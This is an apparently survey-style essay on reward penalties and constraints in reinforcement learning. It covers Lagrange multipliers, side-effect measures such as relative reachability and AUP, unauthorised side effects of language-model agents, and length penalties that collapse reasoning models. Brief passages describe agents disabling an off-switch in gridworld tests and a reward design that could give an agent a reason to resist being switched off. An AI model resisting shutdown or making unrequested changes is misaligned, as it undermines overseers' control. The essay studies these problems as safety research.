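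The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that failure follows a fatal mistake within a fixed time, and that training finds an exactly optimal policy. It also covers only a limit of zero, whereas Roy and colleagues' rule allows lava on 1% of steps. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a nonzero limit that has the same kind of tie as between A and B. If chance makes some failures unavoidable, they expect penalising failure to lead to worse policies.

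Very large penalties can also cause trouble during training, even where the theorem implies they are harmless. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. Suppose an ordinary step earns about 1 point and falling into lava subtracts 1,900. An agent that is still learning falls in often, and each fall produces an error hundreds of times larger than any other in the data, so it dominates the next update. A neural network also doesn't store a separate value for each square, so when training lowers its estimate for a lava square, its estimate for the safe path alongside may fall too, and the agent may stop using the path. According to Massiani and colleagues, it is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for policies represented by neural networks.

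Fixed penalties are a natural way to rank several kinds of bad behaviour. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) built a hierarchy in which each penalty is a fixed multiple of the one below, so that the agent accepts a lesser fault to avoid a worse one. For example, with a step penalty of 0.1 and a multiplier of 50, the penalty is 5 points for passing through an undesirable region, 250 for passing through a forbidden region or finishing in the wrong place, and 12,500 for the worst way to finish.

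When actions have predictable results, this multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid an undesirable region. A designer can choose it by deciding how long a detour is worthwhile. But the penalties grow quickly. In this example, the largest is 125,000 times the smallest, a range that may be hard for a neural network to learn.

### Multipliers that lag or run away

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They built Safety Gym so that researchers could compare methods. It has 18 main environments, in which one of three simulated robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box through a cluttered space, at two levels of difficulty. The clutter changes position every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. Each environment outputs task reward and safety cost separately.

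The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning, the same algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update. Agents without constraints often ran into the clutter. The simple multiplier methods surprised the researchers by doing better than Constrained Policy Optimization, contradicting an earlier result. The researchers also recommended measuring the cost over the whole of training, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage before training ends. A multiplier that starts at zero gives no protection early in training.

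Multipliers also adjust late, because λ is a running total of past violations. In the lava example, suppose a λ of 2 would keep the agent at its limit. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.4 per update, it reaches 2 in five updates, but it may reach 4 before the agent has learned to avoid lava. It then falls by only 0.1 per update, so the penalty stays too high for another 20 updates and the agent is overcautious. Once λ is low enough, the agent may start crossing lava again, and the cycle repeats.

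Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reduce this delay with a second penalty that responds immediately. While the agent is over the limit by an amount g, the effective multiplier is

λ + αg/(‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here α sets the strength of the correction and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy. The stronger the response, the smaller the correction, so the agent doesn't overshoot. The extra penalty disappears once the agent is back within the limit, so it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. In tests on navigation and locomotion, agents trained this way returned to the limit faster than those trained with other multiplier or penalty methods, and they earned more reward while staying within it.

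If the agent can't meet a limit at all, the multiplier for that limit never stops growing. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring their character never to touch the ground. As the multiplier rose, the estimates of future return became wildly wrong and performance collapsed. Performance didn't recover when the researchers replaced the impossible rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. They solved this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. A rule that the agent keeps breaking can still dominate training, but it can't make the updates grow without bound.

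With this change, the character could do its task while obeying any one of five rules, which covered lava, the marker, energy, speed and jumping. When the researchers imposed all five at once, the character learned to obey every rule but stopped trying to reach the tile. Early in training, the broken rules take up most of the total weight and leave little for the task, so the character gets stuck doing nothing, as some walking robots do.

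Roy and colleagues got the agent moving by adding a rule that it had to reach the tile in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short, the multiplier for this rule rises, which gives the agent a reason to break the other rules temporarily. Training went faster when the same multiplier also increased the weight on the main reward, which includes the guidance towards the tile. The agent then met all five limits and reached its goal in runs of 10 million steps, whereas the unsuccessful search over three fixed weights had used about a billion.

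The method also worked with four rules on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and jump pads, though training took up to 50 million steps. The researchers still had to tune the method by balancing how often they updated the multipliers against how much recent data they used, because frequent updates based on old data made the multipliers overshoot.

### Limits on the average and rare disasters

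An agent can keep its average cost within a limit and still occasionally do something terrible. In the three-policy example, the best solution uses policy A in 40% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 10, two and a half times the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to ordinary constrained problems for this reason and instead limit the expected excess, the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds its budget. Low-cost episodes then can't offset high-cost ones.

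With a budget of 4, an episode of A has an excess of 6, while B and C have none. If the designer allows no excess, C becomes the best policy. A fixed penalty of w per unit of excess can now produce this result, because A scores 10 − 6w and C scores 3, so any w above about 1.17 makes C the best choice. But the agent needs to know how much of the budget it has already used in the episode, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires include this running total in its state.

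They tested their method on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a simulated car had to reach goals without incurring too much cost. When they limited only the average cost, the car stayed just under its budget on average, but it often went over, sometimes to more than twice the budget. When they limited the excess, it went over much less and earned only slightly less reward. Their method outperformed the existing ones by a large margin on all 16 navigation tasks, and matched or beat them on all six tasks with a speed limit. The designer can change the budget after training, within a range chosen beforehand, and see how much extra reward a looser limit would bring.

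A stricter approach, used by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, makes the penalty infinite once the agent has used up its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts this with a bounded penalty, which assigns a potential to the running cost and charges the agent for each change in that potential. As in potential-based shaping, only the first and last potentials remain in the total, but here the last one is meant to influence the agent's behaviour because it reflects how far the agent has gone over its limit.

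Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, also avoid multipliers. They penalise the square of the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by a fixed weight β. In the three-policy example, a policy that follows A in a share f of episodes and B in the rest scores

10f − β(10f − 4)²

whenever its average cost, 10f, is above 4. The score is highest when the cost is 4 + 1/(2β). With β at 5, the agent follows A in 41% of episodes, at a cost of 4.1. A larger β brings the cost as close to the limit as the designer likes. This fixed penalty works where the earlier one failed because the limit appears in the formula. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism for that reason.

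Wolf and colleagues studied agents whose only task is to explore as widely as possible within a limit. They proved that, in environments with a finite number of states and actions, the final policy comes close to the best possible and nearly respects the limit. Some earlier guarantees covered only the average over training, so an agent could meet them while alternating between A and B indefinitely.

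### What the designer still has to decide

Designers who use constraints still have to define what counts as a violation. A multiplier responds only to the violations that the detector reports, so it doesn't help with a blind spot like the flower bed's hidden corner. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained methods only move the problem, because a designer who can write a bad reward function can also write a bad cost function. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do with rewards. They also expect cost functions to carry over between tasks more easily than reward functions do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

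The designer also has to choose the limit. If lava offers a shortcut, an agent with a limit of 1% has no reason to stay below it, whereas a fixed penalty would discourage every step in lava.

Another weakness of limiting the share of steps spent in lava is that the character can lower the share by waiting on safe ground. Suppose it reaches the tile in 100 steps, 3 of them (3%) in lava. If it first waits for 200 steps on safe ground, the share falls to 1%, although it spends just as long in lava. Discounting and the success rule may discourage such waiting, but the limit itself does not. Limiting the number of lava steps per episode would fix this, but that number is harder to compare between short and long journeys.

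Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can stay within even a well-chosen limit during training and break it on new examples, though penalties have the same weakness. They recommend explicit limits for requirements a system must meet and penalties for preferences with no clear threshold.

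## Broken vases: penalties for side effects nobody listed

A designer can penalise or limit only the hazards they have thought of, such as lava. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* what happens to everything the designer leaves out. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such event. Researchers call these unwanted changes side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

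Amodei and colleagues suggested a single general penalty for changing the environment. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. Side effects are also similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the reward for a step as

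R = r − β d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, β is the penalty weight, s is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from b. Because the penalty is finite, the agent can still make changes that the task requires. For example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. But the penalty for breaking a vase should outweigh the benefit of the few seconds the robot saves by walking through it.

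### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which means the agent loses points for every change, including changes that other people or natural processes cause. This can lead the agent to prevent those changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. They demonstrated it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With this baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore eaten sushi.

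The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer still eats the sushi in that state, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns 50 points for doing so. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty for this deviation is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, it ends with 50 − 30 = 20 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 3 steps, it ends with 50 − 6 = 44. With several versions of the penalty, agents did put the vase back, which the researchers call offsetting.

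*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

A penalty that compares acting with doing nothing over a single step misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the step when it hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Researchers therefore simulate a period of inaction from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, then compare the results.

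*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a flaw in this repair with a robot that leaves a house to go to the shop. If the front door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The vase breaks in the simulation of inaction, so the robot receives the penalty when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty, so the robot leaves it open. The researchers recommended returning to a baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the robot a reason to close the door but also allows offsetting.

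### How to measure a change

A designer could count the features of the world that differ from the baseline, but this treats moving a box the same as wedging it permanently in a corner. The designer could instead penalize the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

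Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. Without discounting, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot, at least where actions have predictable results. With discounting it is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route. The stepwise version also covers delayed effects, by replacing R(s; x) with a weighted average over a period of inaction:

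(1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ R(sₖ; x)

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps from s, and likewise for b.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures the loss or gain in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which the agent doesn't pursue but learns to evaluate. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return under Rᵢ after action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

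penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP = R − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

An agent that breaks a vase does worse on every goal that involves the vase. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary rewards at random. They reasoned that an action affecting many goals probably also affects the one the designer failed to write down.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. A penalty on losses alone would not, for example, deter an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

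### A room with six squares

Imagine a room with two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the top left, the goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The robot can reach the goal in two moves by walking through the vase, or in four moves along the bottom row. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each move, so without a penalty for breaking the vase it scores 0.98 on the short route and 0.96 on the detour.

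A state consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. There are five states with a whole vase, since the robot cannot stand on the vase's square without breaking it, and six with a broken one. From the start the robot can reach all 11, but after breaking the vase it can reach only six. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 5/11 of β, or about 0.45β. The detour adds no reachability penalty because every move in it can be reversed, so the robot takes the detour whenever β is above about 0.044.

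Counting unreachable states has a weakness, because the penalty shrinks with each vase broken. In a large room with ten vases, breaking the first makes about half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the tenth only a thousandth, so the penalty for the tenth vase is about 1/500 of the penalty for the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others, possibly with weights learned from people.

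For AUP, take two convenient auxiliary rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. One gives a point for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the other gives a point for every step that ends with the robot in the bottom-left square. If the robot does nothing on its first step, their values are 100 and 99, which add up to 199. If it walks into the vase, they fall to 0 and about 98. The total change is about 101, and dividing it by 199 gives a penalty of about 0.51λ. An ordinary move changes only the second value, by about 1, so the penalty is about 0.005λ. Entering the goal ends the episode, so both values drop to zero and the penalty is exactly λ.

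| Route | Before penalty | Total penalty | Return at λ = 0.02 | Return at λ = 0.5 | Return at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0.98 | 1.51λ | 0.95 | 0.23 | −0.68 |
| Detour | 0.96 | 1.015λ | 0.94 | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase when λ is below about 0.04 and stays where it is when λ is above about 0.95. Between those values it takes the detour.

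### Results in small worlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in the sushi restaurant, the belt with the vase, and a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path in the puzzle pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer path leaves it movable. Relative reachability and AUP's measure performed well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. The measure that checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline state failed the box puzzle with every baseline, because neither path allows an exact return.

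The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. A designer who hasn't thought of a side effect has no such score, so the experiment shows that a suitable weight exists but not that the designer would find it.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, changing one part of AUP at a time. Their version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline.

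| Method | Crate stuck in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| AUP | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passed | passed | failed | passed | failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passed | passed | passed | failed | passed |
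| AUP, losses only | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Relative reachability | passed | passed | failed | failed | passed |

The successful AUP agent planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only single steps. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. With a small λ, agents began to push the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, they never reached the goal, because the penalty for the last move exceeded the 1 point they earned there, as in the six-square room.

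Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar penalty in 2020 from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their agent earns extra reward for each future task it could still complete, counting only tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent whose extra reward was calculated exactly caused no side effects, while an ordinary agent caused two per episode. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

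### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns and for reaching an exit. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward. The side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. The agent never trains on this score, since that would amount to listing the side effect in the reward function.

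The researchers trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| Create patterns | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
| Create patterns | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 0 | 48% | 0.27 |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 |
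| Find the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
| Find the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| Find the exit | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

In the exit task, a mild penalty almost stopped the agents from completing levels and did not reduce the damage. The penalty also led to interference when agents had to remove patterns amid random growth. A λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of the randomly growing cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state.

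*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which came from a neural network trained to compress views of the board into one number. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
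| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% | 111% |

The simple penalty on changed cells sometimes prevented more damage than AUP, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and amid random growth they usually earned none. AUP's results also varied, and in a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. The researchers tested agents on the same levels they trained on, and damage tended to rise with the number of levels. They could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight.

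The researchers raised the penalty weight λ gradually to 0.1, much as some designers phase in penalties for walking robots. A final value of 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and higher values made them stop moving.

### The case against a general penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that a measure of change cannot replace a judgement about which changes are bad. They describe a chemical plant that loses points for each kilogram of waste, whatever the waste contains. Suppose the penalty is λ points per kilogram and the plant can earn 10 points by either of two reactions, one releasing 1 kg of poison and the other 3 kg of oxygen. The first reaction scores 10 − λ after the penalty, and the second scores 10 − 3λ. The plant chooses the poisonous reaction at any λ between 0 and 10 and shuts down above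 10, so the designer cannot make it choose the harmless reaction by adjusting λ. AUP could use auxiliary rewards that distinguish poison from oxygen, but the designer would again have to specify what matters.

Chaotic environments create a related difficulty. If almost any movement eventually changes the weather, an agent that can predict this receives a large penalty for nearly every action. Lowering the penalty's weight until the agent can act may also permit serious harm.

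Doing nothing can also be the wrong standard of safety. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because in the baseline the car crashes and the coffee spills anyway. In 2020 they replied to this kind of worry that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what is safe, and serves only to separate the agent's effects from everything else. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the penalty still doesn't discourage the car from spilling the coffee.

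They also proposed that the agent keep earning reward while its task remained complete, to allow useful offsetting, such as closing the door, without encouraging the agent to break the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent harmful offsetting might also outweigh the penalties for other side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a model of cause and effect to exempt the consequences of the task from offsetting.

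Researchers also disagree about how to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the six-square room, the robot stays still when λ is halved from 2 to 1, and takes the detour when λ is halved again to 0.5. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range can be very narrow, in which case the next reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to harm.

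Later work answers parts of this critique. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) concludes that such penalties suit an agent that will learn its true objective later and should stay able to pursue many plausible ones until then. This gives designers a basis for choosing auxiliary rewards, but they must still decide which objectives are plausible. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. It also describes an alternative by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the designer states how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. In the six-square room, an allowance of 0.02 points is enough for the agent to take the detour.

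### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents that operate software cause side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found harmful side effects when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out long computer tasks.

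Most of this work measures or blocks side effects instead of training agents with a general penalty. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds a separate check for unrequested actions, such as putting extra items in a shopping cart, because a scoring guide written in advance cannot list them all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark software tools as read-only or destructive, and guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. The closest descendant of AUP is the method in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which penalises deviation from a cautious default action and adjusts the penalty's weight during use.

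*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit penalty on agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The paper also tested automatic reports of the errors that earlier actions had caused, and found that these reports can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

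## Length penalties in reasoning models: shorter answers, then collapse

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Its developers pay for every token (a word or part of a word), so many of them subtract points for long answers during training. A program can measure length exactly, but the penalties still go wrong, sometimes so badly that the model almost stops reasoning.

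Reasoning models can use far more tokens than a problem needs. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give the example of 8x + 9 = 23, which an ordinary language model solves in about 50 tokens and a reasoning model may solve in more than 1,000. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut off a model's reasoning partway through competition problems and told it to answer at once. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers when it had done three-quarters of its reasoning, about 75% when it had done half, and nearly 50% when it had done a quarter. Some wrong answers became right. Commercial developers also use length penalties. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists an exponential token penalty among its methods for controlling how much the model reasons.

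### How group-relative training scores an answer

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 12 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

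GRPO can change answer length even without a length penalty. *Cliff* (2026) calculates that it pushes towards longer answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the standard version averages over each answer's tokens, so it discourages a long wrong answer less per token than a short one.

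When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the weight of the length penalty. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, and the designer subtracts 0.0001 points per token. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.88, the mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a penalty ten times smaller, the rewards are 0.990 and 0.988, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

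In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty's weight matters because the gap between 1 and 0 dominates the standard deviation. But all-correct groups are common on easy problems. A model that solves a problem 98% of the time gets all 16 answers right in about 72% of groups. In those groups, the penalty pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength, however small its weight.

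### Why one weight cannot suit every problem

Feng and colleagues derive a limit on the weight. Suppose a correct answer of length L earns 1 − αL, and an immediate wrong guess, with almost no tokens, earns about 0. Solving the problem pays only if

1 − αL > 0, or α < 1/L

L is the shortest length at which the model can solve the problem. α can be at most 0.002 when L is 500 tokens, but only 0.000125 when L is 8,000 tokens.

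| α | Reward for solving a 500-token problem | Reward for solving an 8,000-token problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | −15 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −7 |
| 0.000125 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

With α at 0.001, a model scores highest by guessing on the long problem, much as the delivery robot stayed at home when every route lost points. At 0.0001, it should solve both problems, but it gains only 0.05 points by cutting a wasteful 1,000-token answer to the short problem down to 500. If α were the true value of saving a token, relative to a correct answer, guessing on the long problem would be the right decision. Developers usually want the long problem solved anyway, so their α doesn't reflect what they want.

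The limit on α is tighter when the model may fail and the length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If the model solves the 8,000-token problem one time in five, its average reward for trying is 0.2 − 8,000α, so α has to be below 0.000025. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the average is 0.2 × (1 − 8,000α), and the limit stays at 0.000125. This is a reason to exempt wrong answers from the penalty whether or not training uses GRPO.

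The limit applies to penalties on the absolute number of tokens, and Feng and colleagues don't use one themselves. Their penalty runs from 0 for the shortest answer in the group to 1 for the longest, and they multiply it by a weight that depends on the share ρ of answers that are correct:

α = 1 − cos(πρ/2)

The weight is about 0.08 when a quarter of the answers are correct, 0.29 when half are and 1 when all are. If any answer in the group is wrong, even the longest correct answer keeps a positive reward. Wrong answers never score above 0, so a short wrong answer can't outscore a long correct one.

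The method also protects the start of the reasoning. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the first 512 tokens, and this prefix shrinks to nothing over 100 steps. With both measures, a model with 7 billion parameters used 56% fewer tokens on four sets of maths problems, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. A model trained without either measure solved 96% of the easiest problems in one test set and 7% of the hardest.

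That pattern fits a limit of 1/L, which predicts the most damage where solutions are longest, but the results of another experiment don't. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition problems with a plain length penalty. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5% on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. It fell much further on grade-school problems, from 86.9% to 77.2%, as answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. All-correct groups are one possible explanation. They make the push to be brief strongest on the easiest training problems, and the model may carry the habit over to other easy problems.

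### Four collapses in five runs

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes a model collapse, meaning that its answer length and accuracy both drop suddenly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 answers. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a brevity bonus of 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The runs differed in β, the weight on the length of wrong answers.

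Every 200 steps they tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training it scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% (5,142) | 87.8% (4,753) | 89.2% (4,666) | 88.0% (4,793) | 88.2% (5,111) |
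| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 88.0% (3,366) | 86.8% (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0% (3,937) | 80.6% (1,634) | 76.0% (1,598) | 83.8% (1,823) | 87.6% (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 62.8% (832) | 82.8% (1,812) |
| 1,000 | 87.8% (2,571) | 55.8% (984) | 62.4% (881) | 56.0% (594) | 67.8% (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 61.8% (991) | 66.2% (1,453) |

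When the length penalty's weight on wrong answers (β) was 0.01, a thirtieth of its weight on correct answers, the model's answers had almost halved in length by step 400, with little loss of accuracy. By step 800, accuracy had fallen to 65.4%. All three runs that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse likely.

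One explanation for the collapse involves groups of answers to the same question in which every answer is wrong. Without a length penalty, these answers all get the same reward, so the group gives the model no training signal. With a penalty, their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. If two wrong answers differ in reward by d, each is d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A one-token difference in length therefore gives the model as strong a signal to shorten its wrong answers as a thousand-token difference.

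Lee and colleagues say that the advantage grows towards infinity as the two lengths converge, but their formula gives exactly 1 for any difference, however small. For 16 answers, the advantage can't exceed about 3.9. So the signal is out of proportion to the difference in length, but it is bounded.

All-wrong groups are also rare. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of its groups of 16 are all wrong. At 70%, almost every group contains both correct and wrong answers, and length has little effect in these mixed groups. With β at 0.01, it can shift a wrong answer's advantage by about 0.02, while the gap between correct and wrong answers is about 2.2. Lee and colleagues argue that this slight pressure adds up over many steps. In all-correct groups, the brevity bonus is magnified in the same way, and they blame that for the collapse at β = 0.

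### What the runs support

The second run at β = 0 is the main problem for their conclusion. It had no length penalty on wrong answers, yet it began to collapse by step 600, as early as the run at 0.01 and before the run at 0.10. One of the two runs at β = 0 collapsed, as did all three runs at higher values, so β may have made no difference. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three runs with β above 0 would collapse one time in eight.

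Runs with larger weights also collapsed later, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty were harmful. How fast the answers shrank is a better predictor of when a run collapsed. The two runs with the shortest answers at step 400 collapsed first. In all five runs, accuracy stayed above 86% while answers averaged more than 2,500 tokens, and it was below 84% whenever they averaged less than 1,900. There seems to be a minimum answer length for this model on these problems, and most of the runs fell below it. The first run at β = 0 was approaching it when training stopped.

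There is also a problem with the sign of the penalty. The printed reward for a wrong answer is

−β × (1 − ℓ/L)

This reward rises as ℓ grows. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses about 0.088 points and one of 8,000 tokens loses about 0.002, so the formula favours longer wrong answers. The paper's analysis instead assumes a reward of −βℓ, which falls as ℓ grows. The first formula appears in the paper's general definition, its summary of the methods and an appendix of exact formulas, so it isn't a single slip.

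If the program used the printed formula, the three runs encouraged longer wrong answers, and the diagnosis can't be right. The brevity bonus for correct answers, which all five runs shared, would be the more likely cause of the collapse, and encouraging longer wrong answers could explain why larger weights delayed it. If the program used −βℓ, the formulas are misprints and the diagnosis remains possible, though one run per weight is weak evidence.

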